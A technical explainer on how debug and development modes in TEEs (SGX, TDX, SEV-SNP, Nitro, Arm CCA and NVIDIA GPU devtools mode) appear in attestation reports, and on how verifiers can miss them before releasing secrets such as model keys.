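# Debug and development modes in trusted hardware, and what remote attestation still proves

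## What does remote attestation prove, and what does a debug mode change?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or graphics chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software. Cloud computing created much of the demand for TEEs. Customers can encrypt data on disk and on the network, but a cloud provider still has unrestricted access to the memory of the virtual machines it runs, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A TEE keeps the provider from reading the data in memory by encrypting them with a key specific to the protected program. The processor decrypts the data as it reads them in and encrypts them again on the way out. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that gives some assurance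 of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Intel's SGX protects part of a single process, which Intel calls an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine.

Isolation is of limited use to customers who cannot verify it remotely. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about what it runs, and a remote party checks that statement. The signed statement is called an attestation report, or a quote by some vendors. The hardware usually also has a debug mode, which gives the machine's operator or a developer access that the TEE otherwise blocks. A machine in debug mode can still produce a report with a genuine signature and the expected code fingerprint.

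### One attestation, from loading the code to releasing a secret

Suppose a company wants to run its machine-learning model on a rented server without revealing the model to the server's operator. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer protects a model on its customers' devices. The manufacturer's service sends the model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only after the device has passed attestation.

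Attestation treats the host, meaning the operator's software outside the TEE, as untrusted. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) lists what a hostile cloud provider could do: run a malicious hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), misconfigure the platform, or start the customer's virtual machine from an altered image or with an insecure configuration. The customer relies on the provider only for availability.

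The company first compiles its program and computes the program's measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and initial data, on its own premises. It then hands the program to the host. The program should contain no secrets at this point, since the host receives it unencrypted. As the host loads the program, the hardware computes the measurement for itself, page by page. For AMD's confidential virtual machines Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified, as

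$$D_{\text{new}} = H(D_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{page} \,\|\, \text{metadata})$$

where *H* is the hash function, *D* is the running digest, the bars join values end to end, and the metadata include the type of each page. Each step takes in the result of the step before, so a change to any page changes the final value. The host remains free to load a different program, but it cannot make that program produce the company's measurement.

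After it starts, the program generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then requests an attestation report that includes the public key or a hash of it. The hardware signs the report with a key that the host cannot access. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the SGX procedure, in which the verifier begins the exchange by sending a nonce, a number used only once. The nonce prevents the host from passing off an old report as a new one.

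The report goes to the verifier, a party or service that checks it against an appraisal policy, which lists the values a report must have. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into steps. The verifier parses the report, checks the signature and certificates against the manufacturer's endorsements, compares the contents with reference values under the policy, and signs its own result. The relying party is whoever acts on that result, in this case the company's key server, which encrypts the model's key to the public key in the report and sends the encrypted key. Only a holder of the matching private key can decrypt it, and if the TEE works, only the program has that private key.

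Powell writes that attestation "delays and delegates the security decision" to the customer. The host can still launch the wrong program, or the right program in an unsafe configuration, so the customer protects its secret by withholding it until after the check. If the check is careless, the customer may release a key to an unsafe system, and it cannot take the key back.

### Genuine hardware, expected code and isolation

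Before the key server sends anything, the company needs to know that the hardware is genuine, that the expected code was loaded, and that nobody outside can read or alter that code while it runs. A verifier can confirm the first two from a report and still not know whether the code is isolated.

The signature is the evidence that the hardware is genuine. The manufacturer arranges for the chip to hold a signing key and certifies the matching public key, and the verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues state that this rests on trust in the manufacturer, who vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign correctly. ANSSI notes that hardware vendors place physical attacks outside their security target, and that the technology also assumes an uncompromised manufacturer and supply chain. Within those limits, a valid signature shows that a real chip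 produced the report. It does not show whether the report's contents are acceptable. A chip in debug mode also produces valid signatures, although the TEE's full protections apply only in production mode.

The verifier checks the measurement to see whether the expected code was loaded. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, lists the identity of the chip and its firmware separately from the identity of the software build running on it. The separation is useful because a chip can run many builds, each of which can also run on many other chips. A matching measurement means that the hardware loaded the bytes the company expected, but the company still has to check those bytes for bugs in its own review.

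Isolation depends on how the hardware is configured, which neither the signature nor a hash of the code shows. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists "details of an unmeasured state (such as the execution mode)" alongside the software's identity. Old firmware may have a known flaw that lets the host break isolation even when every setting is correct, so reports include security version numbers that show which fixes the platform's firmware contains.

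Isolation requires debug mode to be off, but even correct settings and current firmware do not guarantee it. ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. With debug mode on, the administrator can bypass isolation using only the vendor's documented tools.

### Why the hardware has a debug mode

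The barrier that keeps the host out of an enclave also keeps the developer out. When an ordinary program fails, its developer attaches a debugger, inspects memory and steps through the code. In Intel's *Video Series* on SGX, John Mechalas of Intel explains that a developer can do all this with a debug-mode enclave, but that nobody can debug a release-mode enclave "under any circumstances". He adds that debug-mode enclaves are not secure and that developers should never deploy them in production.

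Performance tuning is restricted in the same way. Profiling tools find the slow parts of a program by using processor counters that record events during execution. In its white paper on SGX build settings, Intel explains that these counters work inside an enclave only in debug mode. Intel's *Enclave Code Debug and Profiling*, a chapter of its processor manual, describes a similar restriction on breakpoints and several forms of execution tracing, which a debugger has to opt in to and can use only on a debug enclave. The restriction makes sense because a record of the instructions a program executed can reveal a good deal about the data it was processing.

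Turnkey, a company that runs customers' applications in enclaves, says in *Debug mode* that the feature is meant to let developers read their logs. It advises customers to keep two applications that run the same image, one with debug mode on for development and one with it off for production.

Intel designed SGX so that developers can move an unchanged program between debug and production modes. The measurement does not include the debug setting, so a debug enclave and a production enclave can have the same measurement. Intel's reason is that reports from the two modes "will look the same, which helps simplify the debugging process". Developers also don't have to prepare a second signed description of the enclave just to debug it. The report records the debug setting in a separate field.

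This convenience means that verifiers need a separate rule to reject debug enclaves, because the hash does not cover the debug setting and comparing measurements alone will not reveal it. Intel did add a partial safeguard by making SGX derive different keys for an enclave in each mode. A debug enclave therefore cannot read data that a production enclave with the same code has encrypted with those keys. This protects secrets the production enclave has already stored, but not a new secret that a relying party sends to a debug enclave after accepting its report.

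### Two reports that differ in one setting

A toy example with four fields is enough to show the problem. Real reports contain many more.

| Field | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | valid | valid |
| Measurement | 9f3a…c2 | 9f3a…c2 |
| Debug setting | off | on |
| Firmware version | 12 | 12 |

The signature covers the debug setting, so in practice the signature bytes would also differ, but both signatures verify. Both reports come from genuine hardware with the same firmware, and in both cases the host loaded the program that the company wrote. The company can conclude from report A that the hardware is enforcing the barrier around its program, subject to the flaws and physical attacks mentioned above, but it should conclude from report B that the operator can look inside the program and change it.

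Report B is authentic and correctly shows that the hardware's protection is off. If the key server checks only the signature, the measurement and the firmware version, it will accept both reports. After accepting report B, it will send the model's key to memory that the operator can read.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an IETF standard by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues for the format of attestation statements, defines separate claims for debug status and measurements. The debug claim covers hardware debug facilities as well as privileged software that can inspect, trace or modify memory across the system. If the claim is absent, a verifier has no basis for assuming that debugging is off. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, written for data-centre devices including accelerators, requires only four claims: a nonce, the debug status, an identifier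 for the profile itself, and the measurements.

### Read access and write access

Debug access can let a host read a TEE's memory, write to it, or both. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidentiality as stopping unauthorised viewing, and integrity as preventing or detecting unauthorised changes. Read access therefore breaks confidentiality, and write access breaks integrity. SGX's debug mode allows both, with separate instructions for reading and writing enclave memory.

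An operator with read access can copy the decrypted model, the users' inputs and every key in memory. The program still runs as written, and its results are still correct. But read access is a problem even when the program and its data are public, for instance when the company only wants proof that the program processed the data. Outsiders recognise the program's messages by its private key, so an operator who has copied that key can forge its messages outside the TEE. Turnkey therefore treats an application's main key as "permanently compromised" once anyone has enabled debug mode on that application.

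With write access, the operator can change the program after it has been measured, so the measurement may no longer describe the code that is running. Suppose the company's program limits each customer to 1,000 queries a day. After launch, the operator overwrites the comparison that enforces the limit, and the program now answers any number of queries. The measurement stays the same because the hardware computed it from the contents of memory at loading, before the change.

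Requesting another report would not reveal that the program had been altered. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a machine under AMD's SEV-SNP can request reports at any time after launch, while the launch digest describes what the host originally loaded. A report from the altered program would have a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the expected digest. The digest would accurately describe what was loaded but give no evidence of what the program did afterwards. The program cannot solve this by hashing its own code as it runs, because an operator with write access can alter the hashing code or its result. The operator could also defeat the query limit without changing any code, by resetting the stored count of queries every few minutes.

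For the same reason, it matters when debug mode was off, not just whether it is off now. Lundblade and colleagues distinguish five levels of debug status. "Enabled" means at least one debug facility is on. "Disabled" means all of them are off, though someone may have used them earlier and may be able to turn them on again. "Disabled since boot" means nobody has used them since the device or program started. "Disabled permanently" means only the manufacturer could turn debugging back on, and "disabled fully and permanently" means nobody could. A report of plain "disabled" would still be accurate if an operator had turned debugging on, rewritten the limit on queries and turned debugging off again a minute before the verifier asked.

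## How do Intel, AMD, Arm and Amazon systems report that debug mode is on?

Intel, AMD and Amazon fix the debug setting when the host creates the enclave or virtual machine, and it stays the same until that instance ends. To change it, the host has to start a new instance, whose memory holds none of the secrets that a relying party sent to the old one. A report with debug mode off therefore covers the program's whole life up to that point, which is close to the level that Lundblade and colleagues call "disabled since boot". If a flaw let the host change the setting while the program ran, the report would be weak evidence about the time before it.

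When debug mode is on, Intel and AMD report it to the verifier in a separate field and leave the measurement unchanged. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves instead replace the measurement with zeros, and Arm reports the state of the whole machine.

### Intel SGX

The processor keeps a control structure for each enclave. The DEBUG bit in that structure's ATTRIBUTES field is 1 for a debug enclave and 0 for a production enclave.

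The application that creates the enclave chooses the value. In a 2017 white paper on debugging enclaves under Windows, Intel shows the function call that launches the enclave, with a "debug" parameter that the application sets to 1 for debug mode or 0 for production mode. This application runs outside the enclave, and the operator controls it. The developer's signed description of the enclave is valid for both modes, so an operator normally needs no help from the developer to run the program in debug mode.

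Developers rarely set the parameter by hand, because Intel's development kit sets it through a build profile. The "Debug" profile turns debug mode on and the "Release" profile turns it off. A third profile, "Pre-release", compiles the code with the same optimisations as a release but launches it in debug mode, so that developers can look for performance problems in realistic code. The text of Intel's white paper on build settings and the debugging paper both describe pre-release enclaves as launching in debug mode, but the white paper's tables list them as "Non-debug". A customer is therefore better off reading the mode from the attestation report than inferring it from the name of a build.

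When DEBUG is 1, software outside the enclave can read the enclave's memory with the processor instruction EDBGRD and write to it with EDBGWR. Neither instruction works on a production enclave. The same rule restricts breakpoints and tracing. According to Intel's processor manual, the processor clears the opt-in bit for these features when the host loads the enclave. The debugger then sets the bit with EDBGWR, so it cannot opt in to tracing a production enclave.

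The manual also confirms that the measurement does not cover DEBUG, which the processor reports beside it in the ATTRIBUTES field of the attestation.

The attributes are also the source of the separate keys for debug and production enclaves mentioned above. An enclave asks the processor for a secret key with an instruction called EGETKEY. Slightly simplified, the processor computes

$$K = F(\text{chip secret},\ \text{enclave identity},\ \text{attributes},\ \dots)$$

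where *F* is a one-way function. Two enclaves with the same code on the same chip have the same identity, but if one is in debug mode their attributes differ by a bit, and the processor gives them unrelated keys.

Enclaves use these keys for sealing, which means encrypting data so that the host can store it but only a suitable enclave can later decrypt it. According to Intel's paper on build settings, neither a debug enclave nor a production enclave can unseal the other's data. If the company's program seals its daily count of queries, for example, the operator cannot have a debug enclave seal a count of zero and then pass the file to the production enclave as genuine. The drawback for developers, according to Intel's manual, is that a debug enclave may need special debug content to run meaningfully.

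### Intel TDX

Intel calls a virtual machine under TDX a trust domain. Intel's TDX module is software that runs in a protected processor mode. The host must call the module to create a trust domain, add memory to it or run it.

The host supplies the debug setting in one of these calls. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the host passes a 64-bit attributes value when it initialises the virtual machine, before it creates any virtual processor. Bit 0 of this value is the debug bit, according to the documentation for QEMU, a program that starts and runs virtual machines. Because the host fills in the value, even a customer who asked for a production machine has to use the report to find out what the host chose.

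*Intel TDX Module ABI*, an online overview of the module's interface, describes four groups within the 64 bits. One of them, "TD Under Debug", contains the debug bit (bit 0). If any bit in this group is set to 1, the trust domain is untrusted. A verifier should check the whole group, not only bit 0, so that its check stays correct if Intel defines another debug bit.

Intel's specification of the TDX module (2025) also describes two profiling features that the host can enable for a trust domain, using bits 4 and 6 of its attributes. One supports the scheduling of work across processor cores, and the other sends telemetry out of the processor. Neither lets the host read memory directly, but Intel warns that both may leak information through side channels (indirect signals such as timing). If the lowest byte of the attributes is 0x10, bit 4 (profiling) is 1 and bit 0 (debug) is 0, so a verifier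 that tests only for debug mode will accept the trust domain. Customers ought to decide knowingly whether to accept it, based on how much they worry about side channels.

Debug mode gives the host much more access than profiling does. In production mode the host cannot use the module's functions for reading and writing private memory, and it can access only the non-secret parts of the virtual processors' state. In debug mode it can read and modify the private memory, the registers and the structures that control how the virtual machine runs. It can also choose which events, such as a particular kind of processor exception, stop the virtual machine and return control to the host. In production mode an unexpected stop of this sort is a fatal error that ends the trust domain. Intel concludes that a debuggable trust domain is "by nature, untrusted". The module also prevents the host from migrating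 one to another machine.

Intel distinguishes this access from debugging inside the trust domain. Software in a production trust domain can set breakpoints, step through code and use most of the processor's tracing features, and the TDX module keeps that debug state separate from the host's. TDX allows more than SGX, whose production enclaves nobody can debug. A customer can investigate a fault in a production trust domain by running a debugging agent inside it, and the agent can communicate with a debugger on another computer. The debug bit stays at 0 because it covers only access from outside. If the agent is part of the software loaded at launch, it changes the measurement, and a verifier has to rely on that change to notice it.

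The measurement does not depend on the debug bit. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the TDX module, describes how the module extends the measurement with the contents of the pages that the host adds before launch. The local report includes the attributes separately, and a special SGX enclave signs that report to produce the version that a remote party can check. Intel provides the infrastructure for confirming that the signature came from a genuine platform, but Swidowski and colleagues point out that customers are expected to check the report's contents against their own policy.

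### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD puts the debug setting in an 8-byte guest policy (a guest is a virtual machine). AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the policy as chosen by the guest's owner, who provides it at launch. Firmware on a separate security processor then binds it to the guest. But the policy passes through the host's software on its way to the firmware, so the host can submit a different one. Once the firmware has accepted a policy, nobody can change it during the guest's lifetime. If the guest moves to another machine, the policy moves with it.

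Bit 19 of the policy is 1 if the owner allows debugging. The host can then use two firmware commands. SNP_DBG_DECRYPT decrypts a 4-kilobyte region of the guest's memory and gives the host a copy. SNP_DBG_ENCRYPT takes data from the host, encrypts it with the guest's key and writes it into the guest's memory. SNP_DBG_ENCRYPT works only on pages in two transitional states, whereas SNP_DBG_DECRYPT also works on the guest's ordinary pages. The firmware checks the policy before running either command and returns an error if bit 19 is 0.

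The access extends to the processor's registers, which the hardware saves to encrypted memory whenever the guest stops. *KVM*, a March 2025 patch by Lendacky to the Linux hypervisor of that name, uses the read command to decrypt this saved state and print some of it in the host's error log, but only when the policy allows debugging. A debug guest's register contents can therefore end up in a log file even if the operator never set out to spy on the guest.

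The attestation report contains the policy and the measurement as separate fields, and the signature covers both. The policy does not affect the measurement, so a verifier has to check bit 19 of the policy to find out whether debugging was allowed. It isolates that bit with a bitwise AND, which compares two numbers bit by bit and keeps a 1 only where both have one. The verifier compares the policy with the hexadecimal number 0x80000, which in binary has a 1 in position 19 and zeros elsewhere.

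The last four digits of the policies 0x30000 and 0xB0000 are zero, so only the leading digit matters. It represents bits 19 to 16.

| | Policy 0x30000 | Policy 0xB0000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 19, 18, 17, 16 of the policy | 0011 | 1011 |
| The same bits of the mask 0x80000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Result of the AND | 0000 | 1000 |
| Full result | 0x00000 | 0x80000 |
| Debugging | not allowed | allowed |

In both policies, bit 17 is 1, as AMD requires, and bit 16 is 1, which allows two threads to share a processor core. The policies differ only in bit 19.

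A verifier could instead require the policy to equal 0x30000 exactly. This would also reject other permissions that the customer did not ask for, but it can reject safe guests too, because the lowest 16 bits hold the minimum version of the firmware interface that the guest needs. In *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, Edgeless Systems lists the settings that its product Contrast uses to run containers in confidential virtual machines. The resulting policy is 0x30000 under one hypervisor and 0x3001F under another, because the second set requires interface version 0.31. Debugging is off in both cases, and the AND shows this correctly, whereas an exact comparison would need both values on its list.

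Verifiers can also misread AMD policies because older generations use a different convention, and Lendacky's patch has to handle both. Under the earlier SEV and SEV-ES, bit 0 of the policy is 1 when debugging is *forbidden*. Under SEV-SNP, bit 0 is the lowest bit of the interface version. A verifier that applies the old rule to the SEV-SNP policy 0xB001F will classify the guest as closed to debugging because bit 0 is 1, even though bit 19 is also 1 and the host can read all of the guest's memory.

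Bit 19 shows whether the host is allowed to debug the guest, but the report has no field that shows whether it ever did. A relying party that sees a 1 therefore has to assume that the host has read the guest's memory.

A guest's own report may not be enough, either. AMD lets an owner attach a migration agent, a second protected virtual machine that helps move the guest between computers. During a move, the firmware gives the agent the guest's saved context, which includes encryption keys. AMD counts the agent as part of the software that the guest has to trust and advises third parties to verify the agent's report as well. They should therefore also check bit 19 in the agent's policy, because if debugging is on for the agent, the host can read the guest's keys from the agent's memory even when debugging is off for the guest.

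SEV-SNP can also derive keys for a guest, but it does not separate debug from production by default as SGX does. The firmware always includes some values, such as the chip's secret or another root key, but it includes the measurement and the policy only if the guest requests them. If the company's program asks for a key tied to its measurement but leaves out the policy, a debug guest with the same initial memory on the same chip can obtain the same key, provided that the other inputs match. The host can then read the key from the debug guest, so data that the production guest stored under it are no longer confidential. The company can prevent this by having its program include the policy. The firmware also includes the list of chosen inputs in every derivation, so a debug guest cannot recover the production key by leaving the policy out of its own request.

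### AWS Nitro Enclaves

An Amazon Nitro enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer starts from an ordinary rented server, called the parent instance. The isolation protects the enclave from the parent instance and its administrators. Amazon's hypervisor creates this isolation and produces the signed attestation document, so a relying party has to trust the hypervisor. On Intel's and AMD's platforms, the hypervisor would be part of the untrusted host.

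Whoever starts the enclave from the parent instance can turn on debug mode with a command-line option. AWS's documentation page *Cryptographic attestation* lists two such options, `--debug-mode` and `--attach-console`. The second option's name suggests only viewing the enclave's output, so someone could turn on debug mode without realizing it.

A normal attestation document contains several measurements, which AWS calls platform configuration registers, or PCRs. PCR0 is a hash of the enclave's image file, PCR1 of its Linux kernel and startup files, and PCR2 of the application. PCR3 identifies the role assigned to the parent instance, PCR4 identifies the instance itself, and PCR8 identifies the certificate used to sign the image. In debug mode, these values are all zeros. The document therefore doesn't show what code is running, and AWS states that such documents "can't be used for cryptographic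 attestation".

A customer can use these values in a policy for AWS's key management service, which then lets an enclave use a key only if its PCRs match. In AWS's sample build, PCR0 is 96 hexadecimal digits beginning with 7fb5c55b. When an enclave built from that image runs in debug mode, its attestation document shows 96 zeros instead, so the service denies access to the key even if the policy has no rule about debugging.

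Debug mode makes the enclave's output readable, which is how Turnkey's customers get the logs mentioned above. A customer must permit debug deployments when creating an application and cannot withdraw the permission later. This rule is useful because a production launch that follows a debug launch of the same image produces an attestation document with normal PCRs and no trace of the earlier launch. If both launches used the same long-lived key, the production document will look correct even though the key was exposed. Tying debug mode to the launch protects a secret that exists only in one instance, but a key shared between instances needs separate protection. SGX provides this in hardware for sealed data, and Turnkey provides it by requiring a separate application with its own key.

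### Arm CCA

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects virtual machines that Arm calls realms. Its attestation report, or token, has two parts. The realm token contains the measurements of the virtual machine, and the platform token describes the hardware and firmware underneath it. The platform token includes a security lifecycle claim, which records the stage the platform has reached between manufacture and disposal.

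The lifecycle states include assembly and test, the provisioning of keys, "secured" (the normal state for a machine in service), debugging and decommissioned. Arm distinguishes debugging of the platform's root of trust, the hardware and firmware that the attestation depends on, from debugging that leaves it alone. Someone who can debug the root of trust may be able to interfere with the code that takes the measurements and produces the token, which would put the token's other claims in doubt as well.

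The lifecycle state applies to the whole platform, whereas Intel's and AMD's debug bits each apply to one enclave or virtual machine. A debug guest and a production guest can therefore run on the same Intel or AMD server. The lifecycle state is determined by whoever controls the machine's hardware debug facilities, not by the customer's launch parameters. A realm's measurements come from its own contents and parameters, so they can be the same on a secured machine and on one that is open to debugging. The verifier has to read the lifecycle claim in the platform token to tell which kind of machine it is.

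### Which design fails safely?

A check fails safely if forgetting part of it leads to a refusal rather than a released secret. If a verifier confirms the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value but doesn't check for debug mode, whether it fails safely depends on the platform's design.

| Design | Where it appears | Effect of debug mode | Result if the verifier forgets the debug field |
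|---|---|---|---|
| A flag beside an unchanged measurement | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP; Arm CCA for the whole platform | One field changes | It accepts the debug instance, and new secrets are exposed |
| A destroyed measurement | Nitro Enclaves | All measurements become zeros | It rejects the debug instance |
| Separate keys | SGX; SEV-SNP if the guest includes its policy | The derived keys change | It accepts the debug instance, but data stored under production keys remain protected |

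This verifier rejects the debug instance only because debug mode replaces the measurement with zeros. Comparing measurements is the step in attestation that people are least likely to forget, and Amazon designed debug mode to make that comparison fail. The chance that a real program's 384-bit hash is all zeros is negligible.

This protection works only if the verifier compares the measurements, because a verifier that checks only Amazon's signature will also accept a debug enclave. A more likely mistake is that a developer adds the all-zero value to the list of accepted measurements to test key release while debugging, then forgets to remove it. This is worse than forgetting to check the debug field on SGX, where a debug enclave must still have the expected measurement at launch. Every Nitro enclave in debug mode has the same all-zero value, so the policy will accept any program run in that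 mode.

Developers are tempted to do this because Nitro's debug mode erases the measurement. A verifier cannot tell one build from another by its debug document, so developers have no good way to test attestation in debug mode. SGX and SEV-SNP set a flag and keep the measurement. A test server can require a particular build with debug mode on and give it a test key, while the production server requires the same build with debug mode off. Intel's preference for matching reports was therefore reasonable for development, although verifiers have to apply the extra rule.

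Separate keys are harder to compare with the other two designs because they work without a verifier. The SGX processor withholds the production key from a debug enclave even if no remote party ever sees a report. This protects sealed data very dependably, but not new secrets such as the model key, so the verifier must still check the SGX debug field.

AMD's hardware reports debug mode with a flag, but a customer can still get some of Nitro's behaviour on it. At launch, the host can give the firmware an identity block that contains the expected measurement and policy and is signed with the owner's key. Edgeless Systems explains that the firmware aborts the launch if either one differs from the actual value. If both match, the attestation report includes a hash of the owner's public key. If the owner has only ever signed policies with debugging off, a verifier that finds this hash can conclude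 that bit 19 is 0. If the host leaves out the identity block, the hash will be missing and the verifier will reject the report.

Contrast removes the need for a trusted signer. It uses a constant signature and computes a public key that makes this signature valid for the given identity block. Nobody generates a matching private key, and calculating one afterwards is infeasible. Changing the policy from 0x30000 to 0xB0000 changes the identity block, which changes the public key and therefore the hash in the report. A verifier that compares this hash checks both the measurement and the debug setting, so its developer cannot forget to check the debug setting separately.

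## What does NVIDIA's devtools mode do to the attestation of a GPU?

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, which Intel's and AMD's TEEs do not cover by themselves. Red Hat (2026) explains that a GPU sits outside the processor's trust boundary and cannot access a confidential virtual machine's memory. To bring a GPU inside that boundary, the operator has to choose one that supports confidential computing mode, start it in that mode, and secure its link to the virtual machine. The GPU also has to be attested before use. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation and kept it in Blackwell.

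These GPUs also have a development setting called devtools mode, which turns the protections off. According to NVIDIA, a GPU in this mode fails attestation. But it still accepts work, so customers who skip attestation may not notice that the protections are off.

### From reset to a signed report

*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk for NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes how a protected session starts. The host writes the chosen mode to a small permanent memory on the card and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then erases the GPU's memory and any old keys and sets up firewalls against outside access before it opens the connection to the rest of the computer.

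The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed (secure boot). It also measures the firmware it loads and its startup settings (measured boot), and these measurements later go into the attestation report.

NVIDIA's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. When it loads, it and the GPU agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even if the host sees every message. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data with this key and places them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts them in its own memory.

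The H100 does not encrypt the data in its main memory, because NVIDIA considers memory in the same package as the chip safe from common physical attack tools. Only the firewalls keep the host's software away from the decrypted model. If they are disabled, no encryption protects the model on the GPU.

To attest the GPU, software in the virtual machine sends it a nonce and receives a signed report. The GPU creates a new signing key at each full reset and certifies it with a permanent key in the chip's fuses. Either NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or a local program then checks the certificates, signature and nonce. It also compares the measurements in the report with reference values, which NVIDIA calls golden measurements and publishes for each version of the driver and of the card's firmware.

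According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU's measurements include the fuses that control debug access, the firmware, the state of the firewalls and debug interfaces at startup, and whether the GPU is set for production or development. The measurements do not include the customer's model or the programs the customer runs on the GPU. A relying party has to learn about those from the CPU's report, which covers the software that sends them.

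### Off, on and devtools

| Mode | Protections | Transfers between driver and GPU | Performance counters | Accepts work before attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | off | unencrypted | available | yes |
| On | on | encrypted | disabled | no |
| Devtools | off | same code paths as "on" | available | yes |

When full protection is on, NVIDIA disables the performance counters that profiling tools need, since they can leak information about the program's data.

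Profiling a program with confidential computing off leaves out the overhead of protection. Nertney puts the speed of the encrypted connection in the early H100 software at about 4 gigabytes per second, limited by how fast the CPU can encrypt. At that rate, a 40-gigabyte model takes at least 10 seconds to reach the GPU. In devtools mode, the driver follows the same paths as in protected mode, so a profile includes such delays.

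NVIDIA's accounts differ on how much protection devtools mode removes. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say simply that the protections are off. Nertney, writing four months later, describes the GPU as fully protected except for the data paths that the developer tools require, with encryption and bounce buffers still enabled. Both accounts agree about the driver's behaviour, since a driver that follows the protected paths will keep encrypting its transfers. But it is unclear from them which firewalls stay up and whether the host can read or write the GPU's main memory, so a customer should assume that it can.

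Devtools mode also differs from the debug modes of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, which give the host documented ways to read and write protected memory. Neither account describes an equivalent command for the GPU. The first general release of the software supported profiling and crash dumps but not debuggers that step through GPU code (NVIDIA, 2024).

The host has to reset the GPU to change its mode. The reset erases the GPU's memory and session keys, so a model loaded in protected mode does not survive a switch to devtools mode. A valid report of protected mode therefore shows that the GPU has been in that mode since its last reset, much as a CPU's report shows a debug setting that was fixed at launch.

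An operator who copies the example in NVIDIA's deployment guide can end up in devtools mode by accident, with a GPU that works but has its protections off. In *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user points out that the example sets the mode to devtools and asks whether "on" is allowed. The reply confirms that it is and that it gives full encryption.

### A GPU that is ready before anyone has checked it

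When a GPU is in protected mode, the driver accepts jobs only after someone sets the GPU's "ready" state, which is meant to happen after attestation. In devtools mode, the ready state is set automatically. NVIDIA listed this as a known issue in February 2024 and again in the August 2025 release notes for its 580-series driver, which cover both Hopper and Blackwell (NVIDIA, 2025). The workaround in both is to attest the GPU before giving it any work. GPUs in devtools mode "will be clearly identified, and the attestation will fail".

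Suppose the company from the earlier examples writes a startup script that sends the GPU a small test job and requests the model's key once the job succeeds. A freshly started GPU in protected mode rejects the job, while one in devtools mode runs it immediately, so the test passes only on the unprotected GPU.

The company might fix the script by setting the ready state first, but then both GPUs would run the job and the test could not distinguish them. The program's behaviour would not reveal the mode either. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent analysis, describes the move to protected mode as seamless for users, and devtools mode follows the same paths as protected mode.

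Even in protected mode, a GPU's "ready" state does not prove that anyone attested it. NVIDIA's local verifier can set the state according to its result, but only if the user runs it with administrator rights. Google Cloud tells customers to set the state with a command after each reboot, and lists checking the GPU's mode as a separate step. The ready state is a useful signal to software inside the virtual machine, but a relying party elsewhere needs the signed report.

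### What the failed attestation looks like

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists devtools mode as a possible cause of a mismatch between the GPU's runtime measurements and the golden measurements. This is consistent with the talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, who say that the GPU's measurements include whether it is in a production or development state. A genuine GPU in devtools mode can still sign a valid report, but the report's contents differ from what NVIDIA expects of a production GPU.

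The verifier passes its findings to the relying party as claims defined in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The middle column below comes from a sample result that Intel (2026) published for its own attestation service, covering two Blackwell GPUs.

| Claim | GPU that passes | GPU in devtools mode |
|---|---|---|
| Report signature verified | true | true, if the report is intact |
| `measres`: measurements match the reference values | success | fail |
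| `dbgstat`: GPU debug facilities | disabled | not documented |
| `secboot`: secure boot | true | not documented |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`: overall result | true | false |

The last column is partly an inference, because NVIDIA's guide and list of claims contain no sample from a GPU in devtools mode. The two failures follow from the troubleshooting guide and the release notes.

No claim is named after devtools mode, and the closest candidate, `dbgstat`, may not cover it. NVIDIA says only that `dbgstat` shows whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled. Those facilities could include the performance counters, or they could be only the low-level hardware interfaces that engineers use to test chips. If they are only the test interfaces, the correct value for a GPU in devtools mode would be "disabled". A policy that requires only `dbgstat` to be "disabled" and `secboot` to be true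 could then accept that GPU, so a relying party should also require a successful `measres` and a true overall result. This matters most for customers who write their own policies, because NVIDIA's attestation kit bases success on the customer's policy if there is one, and on the overall result only if there isn't.

A verifier that compares all the measurements doesn't need a separate rule for devtools mode. In this respect NVIDIA's design resembles Amazon's Nitro Enclaves more than SGX or SEV-SNP. But a mismatch on a GPU is harder to interpret than Nitro's zeros, because it has several possible causes. The troubleshooting guide also mentions unsupported driver or firmware versions, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that attestation may fail because of a known issue with the measurement at index 9, which Google and NVIDIA are working to fix.

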